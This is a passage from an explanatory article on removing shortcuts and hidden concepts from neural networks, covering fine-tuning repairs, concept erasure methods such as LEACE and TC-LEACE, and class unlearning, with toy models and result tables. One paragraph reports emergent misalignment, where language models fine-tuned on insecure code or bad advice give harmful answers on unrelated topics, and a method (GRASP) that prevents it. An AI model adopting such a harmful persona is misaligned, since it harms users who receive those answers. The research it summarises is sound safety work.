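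However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the lack of a barrier doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same mechanisms. The two-number model is an example. The head halfway between (1, 2) and (1, 0) is (1, 1), which gives the training pictures a score of 3c and classifies them all correctly. Replacing only a linear head never creates a barrier under the logistic loss, because that loss is bowl-shaped in the head's weights. A last-layer repair can therefore end the reliance on a shortcut without crossing a barrier.

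### Why clean data can leave a shortcut in use

For their experiments, Lubana and colleagues planted cues in standard image collections:

- In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position gave away the class.
- In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box encoded the first digit of the class number and its position the second.
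- In their version of Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that matched its class.

They trained networks on these images and then fine-tuned every layer on clean images, which had no cue. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), there was no barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original, and the two responded to the interventions in much the same way. The fine-tuned network still used the cue when it was present. A large learning rate produced a barrier and stopped the network from relying on the cue, but it also destroyed much of what the network had learned. When every original training image had a cue, even a small learning rate changed the mechanism, because the network had learned nothing else it could use on clean images.

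The two-number model suggests why clean data are not enough. If a clean picture has b = 0, its representation is (c, 0). The head (1, 2) already classifies it correctly, and the second weight has no effect on the loss because it multiplies zero. Fine-tuning the head increases the first weight, more and more slowly, and leaves the second at 2. Balanced data, by contrast, include waterbirds on land, and any reliance on the background raises the loss on those pictures.

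The same may be true of fine-tuned language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to a model's existing representations and circuits.

### Fine-tuning away from the old solution

Lubana and colleagues' own repair, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately moves the network to the other side of a barrier. It minimises the sum of three terms:

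1. The ordinary loss on clean images.
2. The distance between 1 and the loss at a random point on the straight line back to the old weights, measured on images with the cue. This term creates the barrier.
3. The squared distance between each class's average representation with the cue and without it, averaged over the classes. This term discourages the encoder from responding to the cue.

They compared it with other repairs, each using 2,500 clean images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 90% of the original training images had a cue. In the last column, the cue stays but the photograph comes from a random class, so a high score means the answers follow the cue.

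| Repair | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| New network trained only on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

A network that does not use the cue should have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. The reference model in the bottom row, a new network, fits this pattern exactly, but it was trained on too few images to be accurate. Connectivity-based fine-tuning comes close to the pattern, and its accuracy is 20 points higher.

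Retraining the whole network was less successful on CIFAR-100. With cues in 90% of the training images, the retrained network's accuracy was 28.5% on images without a cue and 72.9% on images with a correct one. When the photograph was random, 46.0% of its answers followed the cue. Last-layer retraining did worse, at 58.7%, but both networks still relied heavily on the cue.

The second and third terms prevent different failures. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the second term, the barrier, raised accuracy on images with a correct cue to 89.6%, which suggests that the network was relying on the cue again. On Dominoes, leaving out the third term lowered accuracy on images with a correct cue to 21.2%, compared with 66% on images with no cue. That network's mechanism had changed, but it still relied on the shortcut, because it had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the class it indicated.

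These results are weak evidence against Deep Feature Reweighting. The last-layer retraining in this comparison started from random weights and used images without cues, so in the two-number model the background's weight would keep its random starting value. Deep Feature Reweighting uses balanced data and an L1 penalty, and either would push that weight to zero. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also had an advantage over the other repairs because it used the original images with cues as well as the clean ones.

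### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

The datasets so far each had one known shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, each shortcut matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the pictures.

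The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the usual mix of pictures to pictures where one or both cues are misleading. "New head" refers to Deep Feature Reweighting.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
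| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| New head | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| New head | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| New head | Both | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the loss of accuracy from a misleading object more than doubled. Labels only for the object had the reverse effect. Training a new head had the same effects, but they were smaller.

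Adding a third number to the toy model shows how this can happen. Let c be the type of car, b the background and o the object, and let the encoder output (c, 2b, 2o). If all three always agree in training, the maximum-margin head gives the score

c/9 + 4b/9 + 4o/9.

A misleading object alone doesn't change the answer, because the car and the background together outweigh it. If we now balance the background but not the object, the score becomes

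c/5 + 4o/5.

The repair stopped the background from influencing the answer. But the background shortcut had protected against the object shortcut, so a misleading object now always produces a wrong answer.

With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO lost 16.4 points on the hardest pictures, while a new head lost 45.2. This is perhaps the best evidence here that training the whole network can achieve more. But without results for a new head trained on the group DRO network, it is unclear whether the improvement came from the encoder.

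Li and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no shortcut labels, though the developer must know what kinds of shortcut to expect. It gives one encoder several heads, each trained on images with one kind of cue altered, and an extra classifier weights the heads. On UrbanCars, where they trained the encoder too, the losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet they kept the encoder frozen, and the method still reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 6.2 points instead of 25.4.

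### Blocking a direction in the update

The repairs above require knowing the shortcut in advance. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Its method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, ΔW.

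Any such correction is a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern responds to one direction in a layer's input, v, and pushes the layer's output in one direction, u. The method assumes that the shortcut affects all the training examples in much the same way and so produces the strongest pattern, while a varied task spreads over many weaker ones. It then works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
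2. Find the strongest pattern, uvᵀ, in each correction, then discard the corrections.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing that pattern from every gradient g (the change that training would make to the matrix):

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains.

One test involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. The task was writing insecure code, and the researchers regard the malicious persona behind the training examples as the shortcut. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% after leaving out incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were 0.0%. The model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of the test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

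The effect was smaller elsewhere. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. In one fine-tuned on mostly right-leaning financial posts, the rightward drift on other political topics fell by more than half.

Removing a single pattern may not be enough if training can produce the same behaviour in another way. The researchers also tried a version that used labelled examples to choose the direction. On the insecure-code task, this version gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time after one pass through the data and 9.8% after two. With GRASP itself, the rate stayed at zero after two and three passes. The method also depends on the shortcut being the strongest pattern. If the task is narrow, the strongest pattern may be the task itself, and the procedure can't distinguish the two.

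GRASP is better described as prevention than repair, since it goes back to the model from before fine-tuning. It also does not change what that model already represented along the blocked direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose this because the original model may use the same feature for legitimate purposes. They want to remove the new link between the task and the persona but keep the model's ability to represent the persona.

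## What does concept erasure remove, and what can still be recovered?

Retraining the last layer leaves the background in the representation, and retraining the whole network often does too. Concept erasure edits the representation itself to hide a concept from probes. Researchers have mostly tried it on text, to stop classifiers from using gender and race. One method provably hides a concept from linear probes. More flexible probes can often still recover the concept, and when it is correlated with the task, even a linear probe can recover it among examples that share a task label.

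### Gender in "debiased" word embeddings

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Early attempts to remove gender from embeddings measured a word's bias by its projection on the gender direction, the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that shrink this projection for words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". Hard-Debiased sets the projection to zero in finished embeddings. GN-GloVe trains new embeddings, pushes most of the gender information into one number, and drops that number.

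Both methods did well by their own measure. Gonen and Goldberg then checked whether the new embeddings still revealed each word's original bias. In one test, an algorithm split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without seeing any labels. In another, a nonlinear classifier learned from 1,000 biased words and predicted the gender of 4,000 others. They also counted the male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the word's original bias.

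| Test | Hard-Debiased, before → after | Standard GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Women's and men's names also kept their stereotyped associations with family and career, with arts and mathematics, and with arts and science. All three associations were statistically significant for both methods.

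Gender bias can still be recovered after erasure because removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn a gender bias from some of these words and generalise it to the rest. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures bias but does not determine it.

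However, their tests have no reference model trained on text without gender stereotypes. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would probably be neighbours even in that model's embeddings, because both words are about care. Some of what the tests recover may therefore be ordinary meaning that correlates with gender.

### From null-space projection to LEACE

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes more directions. It trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what is left. This can take many rounds and discard much unrelated information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.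 The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions.

That method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, aims for a property called linear guardedness. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if no linear probe predicts Z with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Convex losses are bowl-shaped, so the average loss over several scores is never less than the loss at their average. The logistic loss is one example. Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

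1. X linearly guards Z.
2. Every class of Z has the same mean representation.
3. Every number in the representation has zero covariance with every class of Z.

To get from the second condition to the first, take any linear probe. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is simply the score of the class's mean representation. If all the means are equal, the probe can do no better than giving every example the same score. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can lower the usual classification loss by putting a little weight on the difference. The second and third conditions are equivalent because

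Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

where Zⱼ is 1 for examples in class j and 0 for all others. The covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

An eraser therefore only has to make the class means equal. Many linear maps do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W whitens the representation, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. The calculation has three steps:

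1. Subtract the mean from x and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies in the directions correlated with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract this part from the original x.

Earlier methods removed directions by projecting the original representation orthogonally to them. This isn't generally the smallest change that meets the condition on the means, because that condition determines which directions must be removed but not where the points end up.

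Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they erased gender from BERT's last layer, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and of men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representation. The refitted classifier was also linear, so it is not obvious how it could treat women and men differently when no linear probe could detect gender.

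### The eraser in the two-number model

For example, the representation in the two-number model is (c, 2b), and we want to erase the background, b. On balanced data, b has zero covariance with the first number and covariance 2 with the second. LEACE therefore sets the second number to zero, leaving (c, 0), which contains no information about the background.

Now suppose we fit the eraser to data in which b equals c 95% of the time, as in the Waterbirds training set. The average of b times c is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so b now has covariance 0.9 with the first number and still 2 with the second. The formula gives

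r(x) = (c, 2b) − b · (0.9, 2) = (c − 0.9b, 0).

| Group | Share of pictures | First number after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −0.1 |

The mean for pictures with water is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and the mean for pictures with land is also 0, so the guarantee holds. But each of the four values occurs with only one background, so the background can always be recovered from the value. The sign alone gives the right background 95% of the time.

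Placing a linear eraser directly before a linear head is equivalent to using a different linear head on the original representation, so it can't do anything that a suitable choice of head couldn't. With the balanced eraser, the old head (1, 2) produces the score c, the same score as the head (1, 0) from last-layer retraining. With the other eraser, it produces c − 0.9b, the same score as the head (1, −0.45) without erasure. That score has the right sign for all four groups, but it still depends on the background, and water now counts as evidence against a waterbird.

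### What the linear guarantee leaves out

Guessing the background from the sign is itself a linear rule, and it is right 95% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about convex losses and not about accuracy. Suppose a probe uses the erased number as its score for water. It is right by a margin of 0.1 on 95% of the pictures and wrong by 1.9 on the rest, so its average logistic loss is

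0.95 · log(1 + e^(−0.1)) + 0.05 · log(1 + e^(1.9)) ≈ 0.714.

A probe that always gives a score of 0 has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Training therefore drives the probe's weight to zero, and the trained probe performs at chance. A developer who saw only that result would miss a simple rule that is right 19 times out of 20.

The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear probes, and a small neural network could easily learn which of the four values go with water. It doesn't cover every use of a linear classifier's output either. Belrose and colleagues note that the probabilities from a classifier with several classes can leak the erased concept to a second classifier that takes them as input.

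For example, suppose erasure leaves a single number x, which is always 0 for pictures with water and is −1 or 1 equally often for pictures with land. The mean of x is zero for both backgrounds, so x linearly guards the background. A three-way classifier computes the scores −3x, 0 and 3x and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The middle class gets a probability of one third when x is 0 and about 5% when x is −1 or 1, so a second classifier that sees these probabilities can tell water from land without error. Because the softmax is nonlinear, the two classifiers together act as a nonlinear probe.

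### Nonlinear probes and nonlinear erasers

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the protection to nonlinear probes. A kernel measures the similarity between two representations. Using one is equivalent to computing many new features from each representation, such as products of its numbers, and applying a linear method to those features. The researchers erased gender from word embeddings with several kernels, converted the results back into ordinary embeddings, and trained new probes on them.

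Before erasure, probes with any of the kernels predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a probe with the same kernel and settings as the eraser scored between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel (guessing would score about 50%). Other probes could still predict gender accurately. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe with the same settings averaged 59%, but one with different settings averaged 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

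Erasure did more to weaken stereotypes. The association between names and the arts or sciences, measured the way Gonen and Goldberg did, fell from 1.56 to about 0.74. The linear eraser reduced it as much as the nonlinear ones, although the nonlinear ones protected better against some probes.

More recent methods try to match whole distributions, not just their means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the distributions of representations for women and men as similar as possible. LEOPARD erases more when it keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to compress each representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original. The decoder receives the concept label separately, so the compressed version does not need to contain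 the label, and a penalty discourages the compressed version from depending statistically on it.

The table shows results for gender in Bias in Bios, again using BERT. All the figures except the autoencoder's come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who also reran two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. The autoencoder's figures come from separately trained probes, so its comparison with the other methods is approximate.

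| Method | Gender probe | Profession classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing without the representation | 53.5% | 33.5% |

These probes score far below the 97% that a neural network reached after kernelised erasure, although the data are different. Most of the methods also greatly reduce accuracy on professions. The autoencoder reduces it much less, but its results vary with the language model. On a small LLaMA model, it kept about 81% accuracy on professions, while the gender probe still scored about 63%.

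Simai and colleagues also prove that if the compressed version is independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from it, and perfect reconstruction would preserve everything else. In practice, training only approximates independence and perfect reconstruction. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, but gender and profession are not independent.

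In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) compared erasure methods more broadly, across 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After each erasure, they trained a new neural network to predict the concept and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common class. They allowed each method to lower accuracy on a control task, such as predicting the profession, by at most three percentage points. The average excess was 18.6 points after LEACE, 13.8 after INLP, 4.0 after Obliviator (the strongest earlier nonlinear method) and 0.0 after their own method, MANCE++.

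MANCE++ starts with LEACE and a similar step that reduces differences in covariance between the classes. It then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and adjusts each representation to make the probe less successful. It moves each representation only in directions in which similar unedited representations vary, which helps preserve other information. It stayed within the limit on lost accuracy in 37 of the 39 combinations and brought the probe to within half a point of guessing in 32.

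Avitan and colleagues caution that they measured this with one fixed kind of probe and that the result is not a guarantee. The probe was a small neural network, and MANCE++ also trains against neural networks. Because the kernel methods failed against unfamiliar probes, it would be useful to test MANCE++ with a very different kind of probe. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

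### Leakage among examples with the same label

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a limitation that would remain even if an eraser blocked every probe. They imagine a hospital that shares representations of its chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but does not want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone reveals a good deal about the tube. The relevant measure is how much more the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

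In the two-number model, the equivalent is to look only at waterbirds. After erasure on the correlated data, their values are 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land. A linear probe trained on waterbirds alone can separate these perfectly, while one trained on all the pictures learns nothing. We can split the covariance between the erased number and the background into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within each type of bird + covariance between the averages for each type.

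The second part is 0.171 because waterbirds have a higher average than landbirds and appear more often on water. LEACE makes the total zero by creating an opposite association among birds of the same type, so the first part is −0.171.

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the task and the concept each have two classes and are associated. If a representation linearly guards the concept overall and still carries linear information about the task, it cannot also guard the concept within each task class. A similar result holds for perfect erasure against all probes. This probably explains the result for the refitted profession classifier, since LEACE equalises the averages for women and men overall, while the bias measure compares women and men within each profession.

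Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the concept's covariance separately within each task class. In the two-number model it turns (c, 2b) into (c, 1.8c), so the background affects the result only through its association with the type of bird. A probe can still guess the background correctly 95% of the time, because knowing the type of bird is enough to do so.

The table shows results on the X-rays, measured by AUC. The first two rows compare only images with the same diagnosis.

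| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, better of a linear and a nonlinear probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Two common checks would have missed the leak. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, as it must. On new images, a stronger probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the representation seemed to reveal nothing more about the tube than the diagnosis does.

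Some of the linear leakage occurs because the researchers fitted the erasers to one set of images and tested them on another. When they fitted the erasers to the same images that the hospital would release, linear probes scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, which is about the same as guessing. The difference between the two methods is the leakage that LEACE leaves even when it is fitted to the released images.

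Most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, and TC-LEACE doesn't remove it either. He et al. also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image encoders. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage within task classes, measured by how far a probe's AUC exceeded 0.5.

### What erasure costs the task

Because the concept and the task are associated, erasing the concept also makes the task harder. In the two-number model, waterbirds and landbirds start 2 apart on the first number. After erasure on the correlated data, the two common groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, are only 0.2 apart, while the two rare groups are 3.8 apart. A noise-free model can still separate them all, but a little noise would make the two common groups overlap.

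He and colleagues derive this more generally. Suppose the distance between the task classes is Δ both with and without the concept, and let β be the difference in the rate of positive task labels between the two concept groups. Linear erasure then reduces the separation to (1 − β)Δ for pairs of examples that follow the association and increases it to (1 + β)Δ for pairs that go against it. In the bird example, β is 0.9 and Δ is 2, so the separations are 0.2 and 3.8.

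The X-rays follow this pattern. About 73% of the linear probe's drop in performance after erasure came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Collapsed lungs were easier to detect in patients with a tube before erasure, and harder afterwards. The nonlinear probe's AUC fell by only 0.021, so the representation still contained most of the information about the diagnosis, in a form that linear probes could not use.

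Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a much larger drop in accuracy on Waterbirds. They took representations from a frozen ImageNet network, compressed them to 128 numbers, and erased information about the background, which was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% without erasure to 27.9% with INLP and 13.7% with LEACE.

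Accuracy recovered when the representation was transformed before erasure to separate the background from the type of bird, which reduces how much erasing one concept harms predictions of the other. With this transformation, LEACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues got a much higher 88.7% from an ImageNet encoder by fitting a new head to balanced data, without erasure, although the two set-ups differ. Balanced data seem better for someone who only wants a bird classifier that ignores the background. Erasure is more useful when other people will train their own classifiers on the representation.

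### One layer or every layer

The erasers so far edit the representation at a single point, usually near the output. They add a step to the network but do not change its weights. The earlier layers still compute the concept, so anyone who can delete that step can recover the concept without training.

If the eraser sits deeper in the network, the layers after it can cause a different problem. They are nonlinear, so they may be able to turn hidden traces of the concept back into something a linear probe can read. In the two-number model, the erased value is x = c − 0.9b, and its sign is always c. A later layer that computes

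sign(x) − x = c − (c − 0.9b) = 0.9b

has fully restored the background.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, letting the remaining layers run as usual. With LEACE, the model's ability to fill in missing words changed only slightly until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6, but INLP had removed so many dimensions that the loss may have had little to do with parts of speech. LEACE's small effect at early layers may mean that the model does not need linear information about parts of speech there, or that later layers rebuild it.

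Their procedure for erasing a concept throughout a network, concept scrubbing, deals with the layers in order:

1. Fit LEACE to the representations at the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the edited representations through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the output, apply it, and continue to the end of the network.

The order matters because each edit changes what the later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the original network might not work on the edited one. INLP is too destructive to use at many layers, because it reduces a language model's output to gibberish.

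Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from seven language models and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73, but it stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions instead. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 when they removed random directions. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on this information.

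The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A predictor that uses only token frequencies needs 2.66 bits on the Pythia data. The scrubbed 12-billion-parameter model did even worse, so scrubbing may have disrupted more than its use of parts of speech. The effect also depends on the eraser. An earlier linear method raised the LLaMA figure to 3.24, which Belrose and colleagues think is because it damaged other features more.

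Scrubbing blocks only linear access to the concept at the input to each layer, so the layer can still use information about the concept that its input encodes nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues suggest scrubbing during training, so that a network would have to learn its task without the concept. They leave open whether the network would instead learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

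## When a model is made to forget, is the information gone?

Unlearning a class of images is the clearest test of whether a fix near the output removes anything, because anyone with the training set can leave the class out and train again. The retrained model is a reference for real absence, including how much a probe can still read and how quickly the class can be relearned. By contrast, it is hard to say what a language model's representations would look like if it had never learned about gender. In small image classifiers, several methods reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to zero but leave the encoder much closer to the original than to the retrained model. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much, so researchers use indirect tests, which usually bring back most of what the model learned in pretraining.

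### Identical outputs, different representations

A model can give the same answers as a retrained model and still represent the forgotten images differently. Yong and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let h(x) be the retrained model's representation of an image x, and W the weights of its linear head, so that the scores are Wh(x). Suppose that Wz = 0 for some vector z that is not zero. Now build a second model with the same head, whose encoder outputs h(x) + z for forgotten images and h(x) for all others. Its scores on the forgotten images are

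W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x).

The two models agree on every image, but their representations of the forgotten images differ by z.

Such a vector always exists when the representation has more numbers than the head has classes. ResNet-18, a common image network, has a representation of 512 numbers, so a head for ten classes ignores at least 502 independent directions. In the two-number model with the head (1, 0), any vector (0, t) works. A linear probe can detect the difference, because for any probe weights v with v · z ≠ 0, the score of every forgotten image shifts by v · z.

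The proof shows only that such models are possible. Whether real unlearning methods produce them is a question for experiments.

### A new head can still read the forgotten class

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used several unlearning methods to try to make it forget one class at a time. They then froze each encoder, fitted a new linear head to images from all ten classes, and measured its accuracy on test images. They also tried a simpler classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over the ten choices of class.

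| Model | What the method does | Own head | New head | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | Trains from scratch without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Random-label | Trains on the class with random wrong labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | Same, but changes only the weights that seem most relevant | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
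| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original model except on the class | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the rest | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | Suppresses directions the class uses, without training | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

After random-label unlearning, a new head recovers almost all of the original accuracy, even though the unlearning looks perfect when measured at the network's output. Output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few steps of unlearning, while the new head's accuracy barely changed.

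The retrained model scored 77.4% even though its encoder had never seen the tenth class, because features learned from the other nine also help to recognise it. Most of the 92.5% would therefore be there even if the network had never seen the class, and only the 15-point excess is evidence of leftover information. Random-label unlearning closed only about 9% of the gap between the original model's score and the retrained model's.

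Three methods score below the retrained model. Gao and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting because they want the class to be unreadable. If the aim is instead to match a model that never saw the data, a score well below the retrained model's is also a mismatch and may be a sign of damage. All three methods were about two to three points less accurate than the retrained model on the other nine classes.

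The reference also depends on the dataset and on how much the model has to forget. The next table gives the new head's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | Random-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% |
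| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% |

When a model was retrained without one class of CIFAR-100, a new head recognized that class more accurately on the retrained model than on the original. The result is noisy because it covers only five classes with 100 test images each. Accuracy on a single class also rises if the new head predicts that label too often. Still, a high score here does not prove that the model remembers the class, since the retrained model had no examples of it in training.

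Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found the same contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured how well a prototype of each class identifies its images. After random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was about 52 points more recoverable than in a retrained model. On CIFAR-100 the gap was small, because retraining itself did little to hide such fine-grained classes.

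### How the head hides a class

Gao and colleagues trace the effect to a mismatch between the head and the encoder, which they call feature-classifier misalignment. Late in training, image classifiers tend towards a regular arrangement called neural collapse. The representations of each class gather around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the head's weights for each class point towards that class's average. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still pointed towards their averages, but those for the forgotten class did not.

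Suppose a network has three classes whose averages have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two different averages is −1/2. Suppose also that the head's weights equal these averages and every image lies exactly at its class average. Reversing the sign of class 1's weights alone is then enough to make the network forget class 1.

| Image | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 before | Scores after |
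|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | −1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| Class 2 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 1/2, 1, −1/2 |
| Class 3 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 1/2, −1/2, 1 |

The network now never answers "class 1" for an image of class 1, and still gets every image of the other classes right. The encoder is unchanged, and reversing the sign again restores everything.

Gao and colleagues prove that training can lead to much the same arrangement. They assume that the original network has collapsed in this way, that the class averages stay fixed, and that unlearning raises the loss on the forgotten class k while lowering it on the others. The best weights for the forgotten class are then

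−(1 − γ)μₖ,

where μₖ is the class average and γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights for every other class tilt slightly towards μₖ, so those classes take over the forgotten images.

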